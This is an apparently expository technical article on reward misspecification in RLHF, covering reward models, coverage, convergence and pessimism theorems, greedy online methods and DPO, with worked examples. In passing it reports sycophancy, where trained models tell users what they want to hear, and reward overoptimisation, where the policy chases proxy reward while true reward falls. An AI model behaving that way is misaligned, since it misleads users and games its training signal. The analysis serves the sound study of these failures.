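# Reward misspecification in RLHF and the limits of its theoretical guarantees

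## How RLHF works and what a guarantee about it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Developers turned to it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or clarity, are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, set the three-stage form that most later work follows.

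The true reward, written r*, scores responses as the designers intend, but nobody can observe it directly. Training instead maximises the proxy reward, r̂, which is the score that the learned reward model gives. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two that more data of the same kind would not remove. Several theorems show that RLHF yields a nearly optimal language model if the labels, the data and the optimiser meet certain conditions.

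### The pipeline

RLHF starts with a model already trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Mathematically, the model is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the rest of the process into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

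In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses from experts and adjust the model to minimise the average of −log π(y|x) over them. The loss is small when the model gives the experts' responses a high probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the experts' responses and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The model therefore learns to imitate the experts, and it usually becomes the reference policy π_ref from which the rest of the process starts. But good demonstrations are expensive, and for politeness or tone there is seldom one correct response to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

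In the next stage, annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which is correct but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't record which of these properties led the annotator to prefer it.

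To turn such choices into scores, nearly all of the theory relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger sum. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the logistic formula follows exactly. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to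 a prompt changes no prediction, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable. With yᵢ⁺ for the preferred response in the i-th of n comparisons and yᵢ⁻ for the other, the loss to minimise is

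L(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

A pair of responses adds almost nothing to the loss when the reward model scores the preferred response far above the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and roughly the difference between the scores when it scores the preferred response far below the other. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting the reward model is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

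Policy optimisation then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The first term favours high scores. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets its price: small β means strong optimisation. Developers include the penalty because they expect r̂ to be less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from. If π may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

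π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

The solution reweights the reference policy's responses. Raising a response's proxy reward by β multiplies its probability relative to that of any other response by e, about 2.7. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps probability zero at any β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to the two-stage procedure, inverts the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which lets it fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

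Because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward, small errors in the reward can have large effects. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part and shows that the spurious part contributes an extra exponential factor to the optimal policy. A spurious feature is one that goes with preferred responses in the data without making them better. If two responses have equal quality and equal probability under π_ref, but such a feature adds 0.5 to the proxy reward of the first, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators would choose the first only 62% of the time. The optimal policy reproduces those odds when β = 1, but when β = 0.1 it produces the first response about 148 times as often as the second.

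No developer computes the exact solution for a language model, because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 responses of a hundred tokens. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the higher-scoring responses more likely.

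### The form of a guarantee

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy's responses. A guarantee is a bound on suboptimality, the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) between a comparison policy π*, often the best one, and the policy π̂ that training returns. A good recent specimen comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. With a suitable choice of β, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

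J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c·√(C(π*)·log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, which appears under a square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many. |Π| is the number of policies available to training. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so it can stay useful even when there are very many policies. C(π*) measures coverage, or how well the comparison data represent the responses π* would produce. It is the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over those responses. It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as π* favours responses the reference policy rarely gives.

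The constant c grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. Huang and colleagues regard this as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, and Liu and colleagues explain why in their survey. The information in a comparison is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 for two equally good responses and about 0.018 when their rewards differ by 4. Annotators agree almost unanimously when the gap is that large, so their choices reveal very little about its size.

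Huang and colleagues prove the theorem for a variant of DPO, not for the standard procedure. The variant adds a χ² penalty, which grows much more steeply for large departures from the reference policy. For plain DPO, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class, even when they cover the comparison policy well. In 2023, Banghua Zhu and colleagues proved an early, similar theorem for rewards that are linear in known features. According to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), later work on the KL-penalised objective has obtained faster rates under suitable assumptions.

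### The assumptions, in pipeline order

The first assumption is that annotators' labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is restrictive. Under this model, annotators who prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one must prefer A to C by nine to one. The model also gives all annotators the same r*. Liu and colleagues observe that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward estimate. The second assumption, which does not appear in the mathematics, is that annotators choose as the designers would wish. In a theorem, r* is the function that generates the annotators' choices, and it is the true reward only if this second assumption holds. If annotators favour flattery, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees a nearly optimal policy for a reward that includes flattery.

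The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward, or the optimal policy, lies in the class of functions that training can fit. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) call this the key assumption behind the two-stage pipeline and argue that it often fails. One reason they give is the size of reward models, citing InstructGPT, which paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. Parameter counts are only rough evidence that realizability fails, because judging a response may well be simpler than writing one, and a small model could in principle represent the true reward.

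Coverage matters because the reward model is trained on one distribution of responses and used on another. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the gap between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage factor. When the prompts stay the same, this factor is the square root of the coefficient C in the bound of Huang and colleagues.

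Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that rewards run from 0 to 1 and the trained policy produces only responses from a set that the reference policy visits 1% of the time, in the same relative proportions. Then C is 100 and the factor is 10. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 looks excellent on the training distribution, but the average error under the new policy can be as large as 0.5. The error reaches this bound if the reward model overrates every response in the rare set by 0.5 and is perfect elsewhere. A developer could not easily check the root-mean-square error, because it is a distance from r*, and pairwise labels do not normally reveal it.

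Most of the theory assumes exact optimisation, meaning that training finds the true maximiser of its objective. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticise earlier analyses for this and for coverage assumptions that real data rarely meet. Their own bound includes an optimisation error, which shrinks as gradient training takes more steps. But they assume the true reward is known and linear in its features, and their n is the number of prompts, not comparisons, so the result leaves out the reward-learning stage. A smaller problem, raised by Tang and colleagues, is that training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled responses and often clips extreme values for stability. Clipping changes the objective, and taking more samples does not remove the difference.

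Last, the data source must stay fixed. Huang and colleagues assume that prompts come from one distribution, both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and one preference rule labels every pair. Tang and colleagues write that in practice, reward models usually learn from the outputs of earlier policies or mixtures of those policies. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses helps with coverage, but the responses being compared then depend on earlier training, so the data are no longer independent draws from a single source.

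### Four sources of reward error

Violations of these assumptions affect the policy mostly through errors in r̂. The simplest source of error is having too few comparisons (a small n), which makes the fitted reward reflect chance features of the sample. Collecting more comparisons reduces this error at the rate the theorems give.

Poor coverage is harder to fix by collecting more data. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response once in a million times. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, so the expected number of this kind is 0.2, and doubling the dataset raises it only to 0.4. With infinite data the error would disappear, provided the reference policy gives such responses any probability at all, but no annotation budget is large enough to approach that limit. Data from other sources helps more, especially comparisons between responses that the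 newly trained policy produces. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that methods which gather such feedback during training suffer less from overoptimisation, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. They also note that the feedback is costly and, in many settings, impractical to collect.

If the reward class does not contain the true reward, the fitted reward will have an error that more data of the same kind cannot remove. This is misspecification in the strict sense. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted reward converges to the approximation that works best on the responses in the data. A limited model will therefore tend to fit common responses well at the expense of rare ones, and optimisation may move the policy towards the rare ones. Shi and colleagues separate this error from sampling error by assuming infinite data and perfect optimisation, and find that two-stage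 RLHF can still return a suboptimal policy. DPO has a similar error when the policy class is too small. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO, even with unlimited comparisons, produces a policy with lower expected true reward than the starting model.

The remaining source is annotators who favour the wrong thing. More data does some harm here, because the reward model becomes steadily more confident in a preference the designers never wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists sycophancy among the common failures of RLHF, with the model telling users what they want to hear because the preference data reward agreement. Ordinary validation does not catch this, because the same annotators labelled the comparisons held back from training, and a reward model that has absorbed their bias will score better on them.

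The sources can also combine. In the PRISM example, an annotator who cared only about accuracy would still have picked the longer answer. If the correct answers in a dataset are nearly always the longer ones, the comparisons barely distinguish a reward for accuracy from a reward for length, even though every label is sound. Adding comparisons of short correct answers with long wrong ones would fix this coverage problem. But if the annotators like length for its own sake, those added comparisons would only reinforce the error.

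### How deployed training differs

Companies that train assistants for the public run versions of this pipeline repeatedly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process behind GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning used ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Reinforcement learning then used many reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The weights given to these signals affect the result, and a theorem about fitting one reward to one set of comparisons does not cover how to choose them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch. One of them, in April 2025, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had to withdraw that update within days.

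The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses preference comparisons as the main signal and adds scores from a generative reward model (a language model used as a judge), which grades responses against written rubrics, particularly for consistency over a long conversation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses no new human labels. It runs an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on prompts from an older public dataset and adds a penalty that lowers the positive scores of over-long responses. In such a recipe, the comparisons used to train the reward model do not come from the policy where training starts. The coverage coefficient compares the trained policy with that starting policy, so it no longer describes how well those comparisons cover the responses the reward model must score.

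Existing models also write some of the demonstrations, and AI judges supply some of the preference labels. Liu and colleagues note that AI labels replace human choice probabilities with a cheaper proxy that has its own biases. Theorems about a single round of training do not cover effects that accumulate over several rounds. Suppose one round rewards a habit and the resulting model helps write the next round's demonstrations. The habit becomes part of the new reference policy, and because the KL penalty applies only to departures from that policy, it no longer discourages the habit.

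## A convergence theorem for reward learning and the correlated features it leaves undetermined

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves an early convergence theorem for linear rewards. The fitted reward converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, but the theorem measures convergence only along the differences between responses that appear in the comparisons. A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can remain far from optimal at any sample size, because it may choose among responses that differ in other ways.

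### The theorem and its norm

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y). The feature function φ is known and fixed, so only the weights θ* have to be learned. In a language model, φ(x, y) would be the list of numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its last layer. InstructGPT's developers could train the whole reward model, but Zhu and colleagues freeze everything except the last layer to simplify the analysis. They also assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with this r*, so the labels reflect the true reward and realizability holds by assumption.

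Write zᵢ for the difference between the two responses' features in the i-th comparison, and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where ‖v‖_D = √((1/n) Σᵢ (v·zᵢ)²).

‖·‖_D is a semi-norm, which behaves like an ordinary length except that it can be zero for a nonzero vector. If the weights are wrong by v, the predicted reward difference in the i-th comparison is wrong by v·zᵢ, so ‖v‖_D is the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the pairs that annotators compared. A small value doesn't guarantee a small error on other pairs. Because the semi-norm depends on the dataset D, the same error in the weights can be large under one dataset and zero under another.

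The proof bounds how far the minimum of the training loss can lie from the true weights. At the true weights, the slope of the loss comes entirely from label noise. It averages zero and has a typical size of √(d/n) when measured against the spread of the data. The loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction in which the data vary, so its minimum can't lie much further from the true weights than the slope divided by the curvature. In directions where the data don't vary, the loss is flat and the proof gives no bound.

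The constant γ is the information in one comparison, σ(1 − σ), at the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. Allowing gaps of up to 4, rather than only nearly equal rewards, therefore requires about 200 times as many comparisons. The √(d/n) term in the bound is 0.2 for a reward model with 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, before any constants.

The result also holds when annotators rank K responses at once. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this method converges too, although fitting the rankings directly makes better use of large datasets.

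### Two features that always move together

Suppose that every response has two features, quality and length, and that only quality matters, so the true weights are (1, 0). Suppose also that in every compared pair, the better response exceeds the other by the same amount in length as in quality, so every feature difference is a multiple of (1, 1). The predicted preference then depends only on the sum of the weights. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore fit equally well, even on comparisons held back for validation.

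With enough data, gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at (0.5, 0.5), because each step moves the weights along (1, 1). The error is (−0.5, 0.5). Its dot product with (1, 1) is zero, so the error is zero in the theorem's norm.

Now offer this learner three responses to a new prompt.

| Response (quality, length) | True reward | Score with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Lowest score over all fitting weights of norm at most 1 |
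|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The learner picks the padded response (0, 10), whose true reward is 0. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this choice, so the example counts as reward misspecification even though the reward class contains the true reward and every label follows from it.

Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero. Without a condition like this, the weights would not be unique when each response has its own feature, because adding the same constant to every weight would change no prediction. The example omits this constraint, and its weights (1, 0) violate it. A third feature that equals zero for every response would fix this without changing any score, because its weight could be chosen to make the sum zero.

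Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation causes nearly the same problem. Suppose that 99% of the pairs differ by (1, 1) and the remaining 1% by (1, −1), where the better response is the shorter one. After 10,000 comparisons, the usual large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a typical error of about 0.03 in the theorem's norm. But the standard error of the length weight is still about 0.11, so the score of the padded response, which has a length of 10, is uncertain by about 1.1. To measure the difference between the quality and length weights as precisely as their sum, a developer would need 99 times as many comparisons, or a better choice of pairs.

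### Pessimism

Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. In the example, the consistent weights of norm at most 1 are (w, 1 − w) with w between 0 and 1. The response (3, 0) scores 0 if only length counts, and (0, 10) scores 0 if only quality counts. The response (2, 2) scores 2 under all of these weights, so a pessimistic learner picks it and obtains a true reward of 2. The learner avoids the bad choice but still obtains 1 less than the best response would give, because the data don't determine which weights are correct.

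The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues analyse works the same way with finite data. It takes all weights within the theorem's error bound of θ̂, finds each policy's lowest average reward under any weights in this set, and returns the policy whose lowest value is highest. For a linear reward, this amounts to subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimated reward.

Their guarantee for it takes three steps. With high probability the set contains the true weights, so the pessimistic value of the chosen policy is no higher than its true value. The algorithm chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so the best policy π* cannot have a higher one. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of π*. This gap is at most twice the error bound for the weights multiplied by a coverage factor,

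‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2)·(E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖.

Here Σ_D is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible but adds a term to the error bound, and v is a reference vector, set to zero for now. The factor is large when π* relies on features that hardly differed within the compared pairs.

The theorem's guarantee depends only on the coverage of π*. A greedy learner, which maximizes the fitted reward without allowing for its uncertainty, needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, because one overrated policy can mislead it. The theorem also holds if π* is replaced by any other comparison policy. In the example, the factor for (3, 0) grows without limit as λ shrinks, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee relative to the best response. The factor for (2, 2) stays finite, and the theorem correctly guarantees that a pessimistic learner will eventually do about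 as well as (2, 2).

The choice of reference vector v can change which policy the algorithm picks, because the algorithm minimizes the worst-case loss relative to v. This is true even though subtracting v from all the features leaves the ranking of responses unchanged for any single set of weights. If the reference in the example is (0, 10), a pessimistic learner picks the padded response, since any departure from it might be a large loss if the reward depends on length. It picks (3, 0) when that is the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. If most of the data are long responses, this rule makes long responses the safe choice.

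### How the greedy policy keeps losing

The correlated example relies on a direction that is never measured in the data. Zhu and colleagues show that a direction measured once can do similar damage. Their example has one prompt and four responses, here called A to D. The table omits a third feature, which serves only to satisfy the centring constraint. The true weights on the other two features are −1 and 0.1.

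| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one, with B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

A and B share the first feature, so comparing them gives information only about the second. Only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first feature. C is better, but under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator still picks B about 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, which places A and B above C and D. The greedy policy then chooses A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D. A further factor of one half allows for unusual outcomes in the other comparisons, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, which gives the theorem's figure of 0.1.

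A pessimistic learner handles the same data well. As long as its set of candidate weights contains the true ones, it values A at no more than −0.9 and B at no more than −1, while C is worth 0 under any weights. It therefore picks C or D and loses at most 0.1. As n grows, it eventually chooses D, even though no annotator has seen it. D differs from C only in the second feature, which the comparisons of A with B have measured n − 1 times. The data must cover a response's features, which may be possible without showing anyone the response itself.

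The construction in which greedy choice fails "for every n" contains exactly one comparison of B with C, however large n is, so that comparison's share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows. If the share stayed at 1%, a dataset of 10,000 would contain about 100 such comparisons, and B would be very unlikely to win most of them. The result shows that no sample size is safe without a condition on coverage. It doesn't show that greedy choice keeps failing as more data comes from a fixed source, which does happen when two features are perfectly correlated.

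Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than pessimism. When the coverage factor is at most Λ, every algorithm loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem, provided d and n are large enough. For a neural network, nobody can compute the worst case over all consistent rewards exactly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The penalty works less well for this purpose when the compared responses do not come from π_ref, as in the Rufus-Air recipe.

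### What later theorems relax

The bound of Zhu and colleagues grows with the number of features, which makes it less useful for networks with thousands of them. The January 2026 bound of Li and colleagues has no separate term for the number of features. It replaces full coverage with the weaker condition that the part of any response's feature vector outside the directions seen in training shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The loss then falls roughly as 1/√n, with a constant that still depends on how unevenly the training data spread over the directions they do cover.

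The example of quality and length violates this condition. The response (3, 0) has a sizeable component along (1, −1), a direction absent from the data, and this component stays constant as n grows. The condition must hold for every prompt and response, so it rules out such cases by assumption.

About n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent, or n⁴ of the stochastic version, are enough to keep the optimisation error from dominating Li and colleagues' bound. With 10,000 prompts, that is 10^8 or 10^16 steps, though training may need far fewer in practice. The bound still assumes that the reward is linear and known in advance, and Li and colleagues warn that using the guarantee in safety-critical settings without accounting for misspecification "could lead to an underestimation of alignment errors". They add that a stable algorithm will carry societal biases from its training data into the deployed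 model.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop pessimism and study a learner that collects fresh comparisons as it trains. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a preference label, refits the reward, and moves to the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward with the KL penalty. It adds no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Its regret, the total shortfall on the KL-penalised objective over T rounds, grows only as log T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T, so the average shortfall per round becomes very small.

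This is consistent with the failure of the greedy policy in Zhu and colleagues' construction, because the two papers use "greedy" differently. Zhu and colleagues' greedy policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. In Wu and colleagues' setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty keeps the policy random, so every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under π_ref. Data from the reference policy therefore cover all of these policies to some extent, and even a policy based on a badly mistaken reward estimate gives some probability to the responses that would correct it.

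This protection weakens quickly as β falls. In Wu and colleagues' result for learning from a fixed dataset, the sufficient number of comparisons contains the factor (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 when β = 1 and about 8 × 10^10 when β = 0.1. A large β also has a drawback, because the guarantee concerns the penalised objective. The true reward lost relative to a policy π* can exceed the shortfall in the penalised objective by up to β·KL(π*‖π_ref). If π* always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, this extra loss can reach 6.9β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.69, most of the reward range. Reducing it to 0.07 requires β = 0.01, at which e^(1/β) is about 10^43.

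The bound of Wu and colleagues also contains the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier responses can still mispredict a new one. This dimension can be large for rich reward classes. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) replaces it with another factor of log T, but the new bound still grows as e^(2/β). A learner that deliberately tries uncertain responses has a bound without the exponential factor. In the paper's small simulation, with three prompts, three responses and direct reward feedback, greedy sampling did better than the exploring learner under a strong or moderate penalty, but worse when the penalty was weak enough.

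The exponential dependence is partly real, not just a weakness of the proofs. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with only two responses, in which the reference policy rarely gives the better one. Online DPO, which repeatedly labels pairs from its own current policy and refits, can remain at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds because it almost never samples the better response. At β = 0.01 this is about 134,000 rounds. Xie and colleagues add an exploration bonus to the DPO objective and prove a guarantee that holds even if the initial model doesn't cover good responses.

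Regret can even stay bounded under an easier criterion. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* counts only the true reward lost by choosing the fitted reward's top-ranked response, and ignores errors in the probabilities of the others. Under its assumptions, the total expected loss of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed constant however long training runs. With a fixed set of comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. In a simulation with six responses, the loss was close to zero well before round 100.

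Much of this speed comes from a margin condition, which requires the best response to beat all others by at least some fixed amount under every reward in the class. If the weights can move continuously from a reward that favours one response to one that favours another, some weights in between produce a tie, which violates the condition. Ordinary linear reward classes therefore generally fail it. The class fitted in the simulation also fails it, as the paper acknowledges, although the true reward there does have a clear margin. The experiment suggests that the fast rate may hold in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

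All of these online results assume realizability. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, which adds a term to the regret for the distance between the true reward and the closest one in the class.

### The case for such theorems

One use of the theorems, despite their strong assumptions, is to distinguish the number of comparisons from their coverage, which a developer watching validation accuracy could easily confuse. In the correlated example, validation accuracy is as high as the label noise permits, but the policy is still the worst available. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues also implies that a better algorithm can't make up for missing coverage.

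The theory also helps developers choose which comparisons to label next. With fixed features, Σ_D depends only on the responses in each pair and not on the labels, so a developer can compute it before paying any annotators. In the example, it has an eigenvalue of zero along (1, −1), which shows that the comparisons cannot determine the weights in that direction. Zhu and colleagues propose asking about the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. Among the three available responses, that pair is (3, 0) and (0, 10). Annotators prefer (3, 0) 95% of the time under the true weights, but would do so only 3% of the time under the weights (0.5, 0.5), so a single label in favour of (3, 0) is about 32 times as likely under the true weights. More comparisons along (1, 1) would not distinguish the two sets of weights, however many were collected.

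In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use coverage to explain the gap between online RLHF and methods such as DPO that learn from a fixed dataset. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they prove that online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, and so avoids DPO's dependence on the worst-covered policy. Their hybrid method, which learns preferences from the fixed dataset but enforces the KL penalty with new samples from the policy, outperformed purely offline methods. This is some evidence that the theory identifies a real cause of the gap, since it led to a change in training that helped.

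These benefits depend on having the right features. The eigenvalue check works in the example because quality and length are separate entries in φ. Nobody has a feature that measures quality directly, and a pretrained network's features may mix quality with length in every entry. If φ contains only the sum of the two, Σ_D is a single positive number and the check passes. Choosing better pairs would not help, because no weight on that sum rewards quality alone.

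## Reward models that stay wrong with unlimited data

Maximum likelihood converges even when no reward in the class can reproduce the annotators' choices. Halbert White showed this for statistical models in general in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). When the reward model is misspecified, the estimate converges to the reward in the class whose predictions are closest to the annotators' choice probabilities on the pairs they compared, and that reward may rank responses wrongly.

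### The limit depends on the pairs

Suppose annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, while a reward r predicts q = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Over many labels, the average training loss on this pair is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = H(p) + d(p, q).

H(p) reflects how much the annotators disagree and does not depend on r. The other term, d(p, q), is the KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, the fitted reward therefore minimises the average of d(p, q) over all pairs, weighted by each pair's share of the comparisons.

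If the class contains the reward behind the labels, that reward makes every term zero, whatever the weights. Otherwise, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the weights determine the compromise. In the lecture notes *5601 Notes*, Geyer (2003) calls the limit "the best approximation to the truth possible within the assumed model". A reward model predicts only the label and takes the choice of pairs as given. Vuong extended White's theory to such conditional predictions in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*.

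*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* contains a small example. Three responses, here called P, Q and R, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the class allows only scores of the form (t, −t, 0). The paper states the example for DPO, which uses the same likelihood, so it applies equally to a reward model with this class. The best value of t depends on which pair the annotators compare:

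| Pair compared | True difference in reward | Best t | Scores of P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Q and R | 2 | −2 | −2, 2, 0 |
| P and R | 1 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 |

If the annotators compare all three pairs equally often, t converges to about −0.43. Q then comes first, as it should, although R wrongly scores above P. But if comparisons of P with R make up more than about 65% of the data, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, t becomes positive and Q, the best response, comes last. This happens even though every label is sound and annotators can compare every pair as often as the developer likes. Good coverage does not prevent it either, since a uniform reference policy over the three responses has a coverage coefficient of at most 3 for any policy.

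Misspecification also affects standard errors. The usual standard errors rely on the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood being equal to its average curvature at the true parameters, which holds when the model is correct. Geyer's notes show that the two quantities generally differ in a false model, so a valid standard error needs both. White constructed tests for misspecification that check whether they are equal. These tests compare the model with the labels, so they cannot detect a problem when the model fits the labels perfectly but the labels reward the wrong thing.

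### When the labels reward length

The three responses from the previous section had (quality, length) values of (3, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2). The designers care only about quality, so the true weights are (1, 0). Suppose now that quality and length vary independently across the compared pairs, which removes the earlier problem, but the annotators also like length and choose according to the weights (1, 0.5).

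Maximum likelihood converges to (1, 0.5), because this reward lies in the class and matches the labels exactly. It scores the three responses 3, 5 and 3, so the learner picks the padded response (0, 10), whose true reward is 0. The matrix Σ_D has no zero eigenvalue, validation accuracy is as high as the label noise allows, and White's tests would not detect a problem.

Pessimism helps only while data are scarce. Suppose each weight is uncertain by u, so the learner considers quality weights from 1 − u to 1 + u and length weights from 0.5 − u to 0.5 + u. The lowest possible score is then 3 − 3u for (3, 0) and 5 − 10u for (0, 10). A pessimistic learner picks the response whose lowest score is higher, which is (3, 0), the best response, while u exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29), and the padded response once u falls below that. If the responses in every pair differ by one unit in both quality and length,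 in random directions, the usual 95% intervals narrow to ±2/7 after about 260 comparisons, and from then on the learner loses 3 units of true reward.

A richer reward class would fix the ranking of P, Q and R, but it would not correct the bias from annotators who favour length or agreement, because the simpler class already reproduces their preferences.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

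r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt. DPO substitutes the rest, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry loss,

−(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(β·log(π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)) − β·log(π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ))),

and adjusts the language model itself to minimise it. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the other.

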